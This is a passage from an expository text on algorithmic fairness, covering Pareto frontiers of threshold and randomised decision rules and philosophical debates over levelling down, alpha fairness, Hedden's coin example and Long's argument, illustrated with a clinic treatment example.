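Each of these results concerns a single constraint, and most require it to hold exactly. In 2026 Wilms and Heitz described the entire range of trade-offs between the decision-maker's utility and fairness. They call a rule Pareto-optimal if no other rule does better on one of the two without doing worse on the other. Together these rules form the Pareto frontier.

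In their first theorem, Wilms and Heitz prove that among all rules that give a single group a certain average utility, the best one for the decision-maker is either a lower-bound or an upper-bound threshold. The proof uses exchanges like the one with the defendants, except that these keep the subjects' utility constant. In group B of the hospital example, treating four more patients at 0.6 and one fewer at 0.9 leaves the patients' total unchanged, since 4 × 0.20 = 0.80. The hospital gains 4 × 0.40 − 0.85 = 0.75. Wilms and Heitz go through every arrangement of the two gains and find that a profitable exchange exists unless the rule is a threshold.

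The second theorem is that if a fairness score depends only on the groups' average utilities, every rule on the frontier uses a threshold in each group. Otherwise, replacing the part of the rule that is not a threshold with the best threshold for the same average would leave the score unchanged and raise the decision-maker's utility. The theorem covers scores that cannot be expressed as a single equation, such as the utility of the worst-off group or a sum that gives extra weight to disadvantaged groups. The averages may also be conditional on Y or D, so equal opportunity and predictive parity are special cases, but equalized odds is again excluded.

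The theorem omits one exception. When the doctor's payoffs are the same as the patients', any exchange that keeps a group's average utility constant also keeps the doctor's utility constant. Threshold rules are then still optimal, but so are many other rules.

One can find the frontier by trying every combination of thresholds on a fine grid and discarding those that another combination beats. Wilms and Heitz did this for two simulated groups of equal size, with average probabilities of 45% and 62.5% and the payoffs from the hospital example. They tested 1,000 thresholds per group, each as a lower and an upper bound, which gives four million rules. With the payoffs for statistical parity, the frontier contained only lower-bound thresholds. With the hospital's payoffs, it switched to an upper-bound threshold for the better-off group once the gap in average utility had to be below about 0.18.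 At the switch, the rule treats everybody in the better-off group and those in the worse-off group whose probability is above 42%. From there on, the only way to narrow the gap without a large loss of utility for the decision-maker is to turn away the patients in the better-off group who are most likely to be ill. At exact equality, using only lower-bound thresholds would give the decision-maker considerably less utility.

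Finding the frontier requires only the distribution of p within each group, not a good prediction for each person. An auditor could therefore estimate the frontier without access to the decision-maker's model.

Wilms and Heitz also compared their rules with Liu and Vicente's method, which trains models for accuracy and fairness together. The task was to predict which people in American census data earned more than $50,000. Separate thresholds gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness throughout. The trained model had no information about group membership, yet it came close to using separate thresholds too. When the groups' shares of positive decisions had to be within five percentage points of each other, it in effect lowered the threshold for one group and raised it for the other. Wilms and Heitz stress that this is a single example, but it suggests that removing a protected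 characteristic from the data does not stop a model from treating groups differently if its training rewards fairness between them.

### When randomised rules do better

Gupta and colleagues reached a seemingly different conclusion in the same year: decisions that are partly random can beat fixed thresholds. Instead of giving D = 1 to everybody with a score above γ, their randomised rules give it with probability

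1 / (1 + e^(−β·(score − γ)))

This probability rises smoothly with the score. A large β makes the rule almost a fixed threshold, and a small one makes it close to a coin toss.

Randomising helps because mixing two rules averages the decision-maker's utility and each group's utility, but the gap between the groups can be smaller than the average of the two rules' gaps. If one rule favours men by 2 units and the other favours women by 2, an even mixture favours neither. Mixing therefore fills in any part of the frontier that dips inward, and Gupta and colleagues prove that it improves the frontier if and only if there is such a part.

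They also argue that under an egalitarian objective the dents appear when the decision-maker gains much more from a correct D = 1 than it loses from a wrong one. If the aim is to help the worst-off group, the decision-maker's interests must also conflict with those of at least one group. Their experiments fit this pattern, but it does not always hold. Suppose a bank gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 1 from a default, and every applicant wants a loan equally. All 1,000 members of one group have a 60% chance of repaying. In the other group, 500 have a 60% chance and 500 have a 10% chance. With fixed thresholds, the bank can treat the groups equally only by lending to nobody, which earns nothing, or to everybody, which loses 100. Lending to a random half of the first group and the better half of the second earns 200. Randomising helps here even though the gain and the loss are the same size,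 because many people have exactly the same probability of repaying. Zeng and colleagues likewise find that optimal rules must randomise when many people lie exactly on the threshold.

The conflict with Wilms and Heitz is largely about which rules are allowed. The fixed thresholds of Gupta and colleagues are all lower bounds. In the hospital example, these are the best results with equal average utility:

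| Rules the hospital may use | Hospital's utility |
|---|---|
| A fixed minimum probability in each group | 0 |
| Randomised rules in which a higher p never lowers the chance of treatment | 138 |
| An upper limit in B | 260 |

If the hospital can only set fixed minimum probabilities of illness for treatment, it must treat nobody to satisfy the constraint. Randomising lets it treat each member of B with a probability of one in nine. Setting a maximum probability instead gives the hospital higher utility, though a patient with a 90% chance of illness might prefer random selection. When probabilities vary continuously, the theorem of Wilms and Heitz implies that a decision-maker who can set a separate minimum or maximum for each group gains nothing by randomising.

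### Equality and the worst-off group in the German credit data

Gupta and colleagues tested their approach on two simulated and three real datasets. One of the real datasets was the German credit data, with 1,000 loan applicants and gender as the protected characteristic. Borrowers receive a payoff of 10 if they repay and −5 if they default. Applicants who are refused a loan receive −1 if they would have repaid it and 0 if they would not. The bank earns simple interest on a repaid loan and loses 1% of the loan amount on a default.

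The study compared rules that apply to everybody with separate rules for men and women. With separate rules, the bank could make the worst-off group as well off as possible and keep about 98% of its maximum utility. Eliminating the gap between the groups left it with less than 75%.

In the hospital example, helping the worst-off group, A, reduces the hospital's utility much less than requiring equality does. To do the best it can for A, the hospital only has to stop treating people at 0.4, and it can leave its decisions for B unchanged. It keeps 620 of its original 700 units, or 89%, compared with 37% under equality. Helping the worst-off group never requires a negative multiplier, because no one's gain counts against the objective. The decision rule therefore cannot reverse as long as c_FN + c_FP is positive. Whether the worst-off group should be the priority is a separate, moral question.

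The exact percentages depend heavily on the payoffs. Real defaults usually cost a bank far more than the 1% of the loan assumed here. At 5% interest, a bank with these payoffs would make a one-year loan to anyone with more than a 17% chance of repaying, while applicants benefit only if their chance is above 31%. The bank's threshold is therefore lower than the applicants', and in this situation an upper limit would exclude the best applicants. Gupta and colleagues say that their payoffs are illustrative and that their theory does not depend on the exact values.

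To compare whole frontiers, they measure the area of all the outcomes that a frontier matches or beats. A value of 1 would mean that a single rule achieves the best of both objectives. On applicants whom they had not used to choose the rules, the results were:

| Objective and type of rule | Fixed thresholds | Randomised rules |
|---|---|---|
| Equality, shared | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Equality, separate | 0.63 | 0.96 |
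| Worst-off group, shared | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Worst-off group, separate | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Randomising improved equality a great deal when the rules could differ between men and women, and hardly at all otherwise. In the training data, shared randomised rules looked much better than shared thresholds, at 0.35 against 0.18, but most of that advantage disappeared with new applicants. One reason to expect such losses is that the network that produced the scores was correct for 98% of the applicants it was trained on but only 72% of new ones. The results also don't show how much of the remaining advantage would be left in a comparison with upper-bound thresholds.

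### Searching for less discriminatory alternatives

Wilms and Heitz connect the frontier to discrimination law. A lawsuit can raise the question of whether the decision-maker could have achieved the same goal with less inequality, and they describe a legal obligation to search for such "less discriminatory alternatives". Testing a few other models cannot rule out an alternative, but computing the frontier can, because no rule based on the same information lies beyond it. If a bank's system is well inside the frontier, some other rule would give it the same profit with a smaller gap.

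That rule may be unlawful, however. The frontier includes rules that openly set different thresholds for different groups, which Wilms and Heitz acknowledge may be prohibited. They ask whether a model that arrives at the same thresholds without using the protected characteristic should also count as discriminatory. The frontier also depends on the available information, so a system that collects better data could go beyond it.

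A smaller gap is not always an improvement. The hospital's first step, the one that lost it the least utility, narrowed the gap from 0.54 to 0.48 purely by giving a harmful treatment to 100 people who were probably healthy. This reduced the hospital's utility by less than 3%, so a court that looked only at the gap and the hospital's performance could mistake it for a less discriminatory alternative. To rule it out, the court would also have to check whether anybody in the worse-off group gains.

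## Whether equal expected cost is what fairness requires

Payoffs imply a fairness constraint only if we add the moral premise that groups should fare equally well on average. Even people who dislike inequality between groups can doubt this premise, because sometimes the only way to satisfy it is to make somebody worse off.

### Levelling down

In the original treatment example, errors cost group A 0.30 per member and group B 0.24. The clinic could close this gap by treating 60 more healthy people in B. B's false positive rate would rise from 20% to 27.5%, and its expected error cost would be

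0.2·4·0.10 + 0.8·1·0.275 = 0.30

Sixty people would go through a useless treatment and nobody in A would benefit. Equalising total payoffs in this way would be even worse, because lowering B's average from −0.44 to A's −0.80 would take 360 extra false alarms.

Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi write in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* that some egalitarians, including G. A. Cohen and Larry Temkin, defend equality as the best account of justice, before any compromise with other values, even when it requires levelling down. On that view, the 60 false alarms would make the distribution fairer but would still be wrong, because the harm outweighs the gain in fairness, and an exact constraint doesn't allow the two to be weighed.

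A formal criterion can also defeat the aims of the people who adopt it. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a college whose admissions policy must satisfy a formal definition of fairness. Under several popular definitions, the student body ends up both less diverse and less well prepared than if the college had pursued diversity and preparation directly.

### Maximin, priority and sufficiency

Baumann and colleagues respond to the objection by treating equality as only one possible pattern of justice. Let W_a be the average payoff of group a, among people with the same moral claim. For two groups, their patterns are:

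| Pattern | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Equality | W_A = W_B |
| Maximin | Make the lower of W_A and W_B as high as possible |
| Priority to the worse off | Maximise k·W_worse + W_better, with k > 1 |
| Sufficiency | W_a ≥ t for every group |

To compare them, suppose that the clinic has a third option. A specialist rechecks doubtful cases in both groups, and the clinic could move some of the specialist's time from B to A. This would prevent 5 missed cases in A and cause 10 more in B. With W_a as minus the expected error cost, the options are:

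| | Loss per member in A | Loss per member in B | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | 0.30 | 0.24 | 540 |
| Add 60 false alarms in B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 600 |
| Move the specialist | 0.28 | 0.28 | 560 |

Equality permits both of the last two options. Under maximin, moving the specialist is better, because the worse-off group then loses 0.28 instead of 0.30. Under priority, it is better only if k is above 2, since B loses twice as much as A gains. Under sufficiency, the result depends on where the minimum is set. If an average loss of 0.35 is acceptable, all three options pass. If the limit is 0.29, only moving the specialist passes. If it is 0.25, none passes and the formula offers no guidance.

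If the specialist can't be moved, maximin permits the 60 false alarms, because the worse-off group loses 0.30 with or without them and the two options tie. Sufficiency with a limit of 0.35 also permits them. Of the four patterns, only priority always rules them out, because it gives some weight to B's losses even when B is better off. To rule them out, maximin needs a tie-breaking rule, such as considering the next-worst-off group when the worst-off group fares the same.

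Baumann and colleagues also suggest requiring equality only if this leaves no group worse off than it would be without any fairness requirement. (They write "better off", but they intend the rule to prevent levelling down.) This excludes the false alarms. It also excludes moving the specialist, because B would lose 0.04 per member. In effect, the better-off group can veto any transfer, and its position under the unconstrained rule becomes an entitlement. This entitlement is hard to justify if the decision-maker chose the unconstrained rule for profit.

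If W_a is the total payoff, A starts 0.36 behind instead of 0.06. Maximin would then require moving more of the specialist's time to A well after the error costs were equal, even if each case caught in A meant missing several in B.

### Alpha fairness

Welfare economists usually express such trade-offs with a social welfare function, which gives every distribution of utility a single score. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, ask when maximising one such function produces the standard fairness criteria. The function, called alpha fairness, is

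W_α(u) = Σ u_i^(1−α) / (1 − α), or Σ log(u_i) when α = 1

where u_i is the utility of person i. With α = 0 it is simply total utility. Higher values of α give more weight to gains for people who have little, and as α grows without limit the function approaches maximin. The case α = 1 is known as proportional fairness, or the Nash bargaining solution. For any finite α the score rises whenever somebody gains and nobody loses, so alpha fairness never recommends pure levelling down.

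Suppose that a lender or college can select only m people. The best choice is then the m people whose selection would raise the score most. Chen and colleagues apply this rule to a population in which the protected group starts from a lower level of utility, and the benefit of selection varies evenly between a minimum and a maximum within each group. They consider three situations:

| Benefit of selection | Their illustration | When alpha fairness gives statistical parity |
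|---|---|---|
| Somewhat smaller in the protected group | Job interviews | At α = 0.83, if 60% of people are selected |
| Largest for some members of the protected group | University places for talented poor students | At a lower α than for job interviews |
| Negative for a third of the protected group | Mortgages that may end in eviction | Only at a high α, and never if more than two thirds are selected |

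The first two rows count against statistical parity as a strong standard of fairness. Parity often corresponds to an α below 1, so proportional fairness would select a larger share of the protected group than of everyone else. In the mortgage case, parity can require lending to people whom the loan would harm. Alpha fairness never requires this.

Their results for other criteria depend on how many people the decision-maker selects. If the decision-maker selects as many people as are qualified, equal opportunity holds only when they select exactly the qualified people, so it adds no requirement beyond accuracy. If there are fewer places than qualified people, equal opportunity usually holds at a lower α than statistical parity does. Predictive parity then almost always holds, because nearly everyone selected in either group is qualified. Chen and colleagues conclude that predictive parity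 is informative only when the decision-maker selects many more people than are qualified.

These last results have little bearing on errors of prediction, such as when a clinic can't tell who is ill. The model assumes that each group's qualified members are selected before its unqualified ones, so a qualified person misses out only because there are too few places or because places went to the other group.

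Alpha fairness also depends on where the utility scale has its zero. It requires positive utilities, and Chen and colleagues say one can add a constant to everyone's utility if necessary. But the constant can change the recommendation. Suppose two candidates compete for one place. One has a utility of 10 and would gain 5, while the other has 4 and would gain 3. With α = 1, the poorer candidate gets the place, since log(7/4) is larger than log(15/10). If we add 20 to all utilities, the richer candidate gets it, since log(35/30) is larger than log(27/24). The payoffs in the treatment example run from −5 to 0, so they would need such a constant, and nothing in the example determines how large it should be. Comparing average payoffs between groups avoids this problem because the constant cancels out.

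### Hedden's coins

Other critics reject the comparison of group averages altogether. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that all but one of the eleven statistical criteria he examines can be violated even when a prediction is perfectly fair.

The argument is based on an imaginary case. Everybody receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. An algorithm has to predict whose coin will land heads. It reads the label, uses that number as the person's score, and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. Suppose that the coins then land heads exactly as often as their labels imply:

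| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |
| Share of wrong predictions | 20% | 40% |

The base rates are equal, so they can't explain the differences. Room B has more coins that are close to fair and therefore hard to predict. Of the eleven criteria, only calibration within each room holds.

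Hedden argues that the algorithm treats nobody unfairly because of their room, yet violates the other ten criteria. Since a perfectly fair algorithm can violate all ten, he concludes that none of them is necessary for fairness.

Equal expected error cost fails in this example too. If each error costs the person 1 unit, the average loss is 0.20 in room A and 0.40 in room B, and it is higher in room B for any other positive costs. Hedden anticipates this and says that attaching payoffs to the predictions would not make them unfair.

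Hedden asks only whether a prediction is unfair to individuals because of their group, and sets aside whether it is unfair to the group as a whole. A fair prediction can also lead to an unjust distribution, which Hedden thinks is often best corrected through other policies. For example, a city that introduces a congestion charge can cut income tax for low earners instead of exempting them from the charge. Such a remedy is reasonable when money can make up for the loss, but it helps less when a clinic has missed someone's cancer.

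Random assignment also matters more than Hedden allows. If thousands of people were assigned to the two rooms at random, the rooms' error rates would almost certainly be close. A large gap between large groups therefore needs an explanation other than chance, and when the groups are races or sexes, that explanation may be an injustice. Hedden accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, and says the strength of this evidence depends on how many clear and unclear cases each group contains.

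### Long's argument from preference

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, aims specifically at equal false positive rates. Imagine a teacher who marks papers from two sections of a course. Every paper truly deserves an A or a B, and when the teacher gives a B, it is the right grade 80% of the time in both sections:

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
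| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers that get a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that students like him were four times as likely to get the wrong grade as they would have been in section 1. Long replies that a B had a 20% chance of being wrong in either section, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in the other one. If the teacher had marked section 1 more harshly, so that 3 of its 12 Bs (25%) were wrong, Filbert should prefer section 2, although section 2 would still have the higher false positive rate, at 40% against 15%.

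The general argument has three premises:

1. A higher false positive rate in a group gives its members no reason to prefer that they had belonged to the other group.
2. If an inequality gives nobody such a reason, it gives nobody a complaint of procedural unfairness.
3. If nobody has such a complaint, the inequality is not enough to make the procedure unfair.

Most of the disagreement is about the first premise. Long calculates Filbert's risk after he has received a B. A student who knows their paper deserves an A, but has not yet been graded, faces a 40% risk in section 2 and 10% in section 1. That student does have a reason to prefer section 1, unless they would submit the same paper there and the teacher would give it the same grade.

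The example is also less fair than Long intends. In section 1, 18 of the 20 As (90%) go to papers that deserve them, compared with 6 of 10 (60%) in section 2, so the grades fail the calibration standard that Long defends. The clinic with accurate probabilities and one threshold makes the point better. Its false positive rate was 64% in group A and 10% in group B, but changing only a patient's group label would not have changed their treatment.

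Long's second argument is about what equal false positive rates would require. Suppose a city uses scores like those of COMPAS to give cash to people with a high risk of rearrest. Among defendants who are not later rearrested, Black defendants would receive the cash more often than white defendants. To equalise the rates, the city would have to make it harder for Black defendants to get the money or easier for white defendants. Long thinks the city has no fairness-based reason to do so.

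Equal expected payoffs have the same problem. If everyone values the money equally, equalizing expected payoffs across whole groups amounts to statistical parity, which would also shift money towards white defendants. This happens because the constraint applies only to a single decision. A planner who wanted to raise the lowest average welfare, counting everything else in people's lives, might well leave the money where it was.

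Long's own standard requires calibrated scores and thresholds that reflect how bad each error is for the people concerned. If detention does more harm to Black defendants and their communities, this can justify a higher threshold for detaining those defendants. Long also accepts that a high false positive rate can itself do harm, for instance when a community loses many members who posed no danger. In that case c_FP rises with the false positive rate, and the expected error cost is no longer linear in the error rates.

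### Defences of comparing errors

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman accepts that unequal errors are not unfair in themselves, so the coin example is no objection to Hellman's view. But Hellman holds that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives is an important reason to suspect unfairness, because the data may be biased or the tool may compound an earlier injustice. Hellman also denies that calibration measures fair treatment, because calibration is a guide to belief, while fairness usually concerns action.

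The ratio can be between error rates or between numbers of people, and the two may differ. In the treatment example, the ratio of rates is the same in both groups, but the ratio of numbers is four times as high in B. Neither ratio measures how much a group loses. A group with error rates of 40% and 20% has the same ratio of rates as one with 20% and 10%, but twice the loss if the two groups have the same base rate.

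The ratio is weak evidence that a decision-maker weighs errors differently for different groups. The clinic with a single threshold weighed errors identically for everybody, yet its ratio was 16 in A and 0.25 in B. Hellman's suggested remedy, improving accuracy, is sound either way because it reduces the errors themselves without levelling down. Using race within an algorithm can improve accuracy, for example if unstable housing predicts reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones.

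A stronger defence of equalized odds as a requirement of fairness is that the true state, such as a person's qualification, must be a fact at the time of the decision. In Hedden's example, the true state would then be whether the coin is biased towards heads, which is settled before anyone flips it. The algorithm classifies every coin correctly by that standard, so its error rates would be zero in both rooms and it would satisfy equalized odds, contrary to the second step of Hedden's argument.

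On the same defence, Long's first premise is false. Suppose poverty makes many low-risk people look high-risk. A low-risk defendant from a poor neighbourhood then has good reason to prefer the position of a low-risk defendant whose record is less misleading. The court may treat the two unequally even if it does its best with the evidence. Defenders of this view accept that fairness, in this sense, depends on facts the decision-maker may not know.

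That makes the criterion hard to apply. Illness is a fact at the time of treatment, and a later test can often reveal it. A disposition to reoffend is much harder to establish, because a low-risk defendant may be rearrested and a high-risk one may not. Equal error rates measured against actual rearrests, as in the COMPAS dispute, are therefore not quite what this version requires.

The calibration requirement, which Hedden and Long do not reject, is also disputed. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that a lack of calibration does not make ordinary hiring decisions unfairly biased, and that algorithms should be held to the same standard. The paper is therefore open to adjusting scores afterwards to reduce a gap in false positive rates. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, holds instead that equal predictive values are the only criterion of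 procedural fairness, and treats distributive justice as a separate question.

### Deviations from a just distribution

Hertweck and colleagues instead use group comparisons to test for what they call structural injustice, where shortfalls from a just distribution affect some groups more than others. The comparisons do not define what a just distribution would be. That definition comes from a theory of distributive justice, and such theories mostly concern individuals. An egalitarian, for example, wants equally deserving people to have equal utility, which no real decision system achieves.

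Two of their examples show why both tests are needed. In one, all the students in an exam deserve a B, but a biased teacher gives a C to everyone in a small group and a B to everyone else. Overall inequality between individuals is small, but it all falls on one group. In the other, a bank clerk decides each loan by tossing a coin. Creditworthy applicants fare very differently from one another, but no group is at a disadvantage.

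Expected error cost suits this account better than total payoff because it measures how far decisions fall short of the ideal, a correct decision for every patient.

The right group test also depends on the ideal. Suppose everyone needs at least 10 units of something to survive. In one group, 95 people have 11 units and 5 have none. In another, 95 people have 9 units and 5 have 40. The averages are 10.45 and 10.55, so both groups pass a test that requires an average of 10, although 95% of the second group will die. Hertweck and colleagues would compare the share of each group that reaches the minimum. This is an objection to applying sufficiency to group averages, as Baumann and colleagues do.

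Maximin has a similar problem, because the worst-off individuals may belong to a group that does well on average. To detect structural injustice under maximin, Hertweck and colleagues suggest checking whether members of different groups are equally likely to be among the worst-off 5% of the population. Alternatively, one can compare the worst-off 5% within each group. In the treatment example, untreated ill patients have the lowest payoff. They make up 5% of A and 2% of B, a much larger relative difference than that between 0.30 and 0.24.

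The account does not eliminate levelling down, as they acknowledge. A decision-maker who has to pass the group test exactly can still do so by making more mistakes about B. They discuss an alternative by Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell called "leveling up", which sets a minimum for every group instead of requiring equality. One could also use the comparison only as a test, without enforcing equality. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?* (2022) likewise treats choosing a suitable fairness metric and using an algorithm to enforce it as separate moral questions. A gap of 0.06 may be a good reason to investigate the clinic but not to equalise the numbers by any available means.

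### Whose complaint is it?

A group average is not something that happens to anybody. The 50 ill people in A who go untreated each lose 4 units, and their complaint about this would be just as strong if B had 50 missed cases too. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, some people think of fairness as comparative, so that one has to ask how a person or group fares relative to another. The comparison then depends on what we suppose the person to know about themselves:

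| What the patient knows | Recommendation: expected loss in A | Recommendation: expected loss in B | Clinic: expected loss in A | Clinic: expected loss in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only their group | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| That they are ill | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 1.60 |
| That they are healthy | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.10 |

Under the original recommendation, members of A lose more on average only because more of them are ill. Neither an ill nor a healthy member of A would do better in B. Adding 60 false alarms in B would equalise the averages, but it would give every healthy member of B a new complaint, because their risk of useless treatment would rise from 20% to 27.5%. Under the clinic's single threshold, the averages are equal, but an ill member of B can expect to lose ten times as much as an ill member of A.

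Loi, Herlitz and Heidari argue in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* that a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes have different statistical prospects. If illness is that feature, the principle leads to equalized odds, which the clinic's rule violates. Long would instead compare patients with the same test results, and on that comparison no patient has a complaint.

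Even when ill people in both groups have equal prospects, prospects can differ within each group. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, point out that a method can equalise the odds between groups while giving similar individuals very different chances. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, therefore recommends studying how automated decisions affect the distribution of welfare within groups as well as between them.

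The average does matter to an individual when somebody chooses a policy before people know whether they will fall ill. Suppose the clinic can afford one improvement, which would apply to both groups. It can halve the false negative rate to 5% or halve the false positive rate to 10%:

| | Expected loss in A | Expected loss in B |
|---|---|---|
| Current recommendation | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Halve the false negative rate | 0.20 | 0.20 |
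| Halve the false positive rate | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Both improvements help both groups, but if people didn't know their own state of health, members of A would choose fewer missed cases and members of B would choose fewer false alarms. If the clinic always invested in reducing false alarms, members of A could fairly complain that it was neglecting the errors most likely to harm them. They couldn't base this complaint on equalized odds, because the error rates are the same in both groups whichever improvement the clinic chooses.
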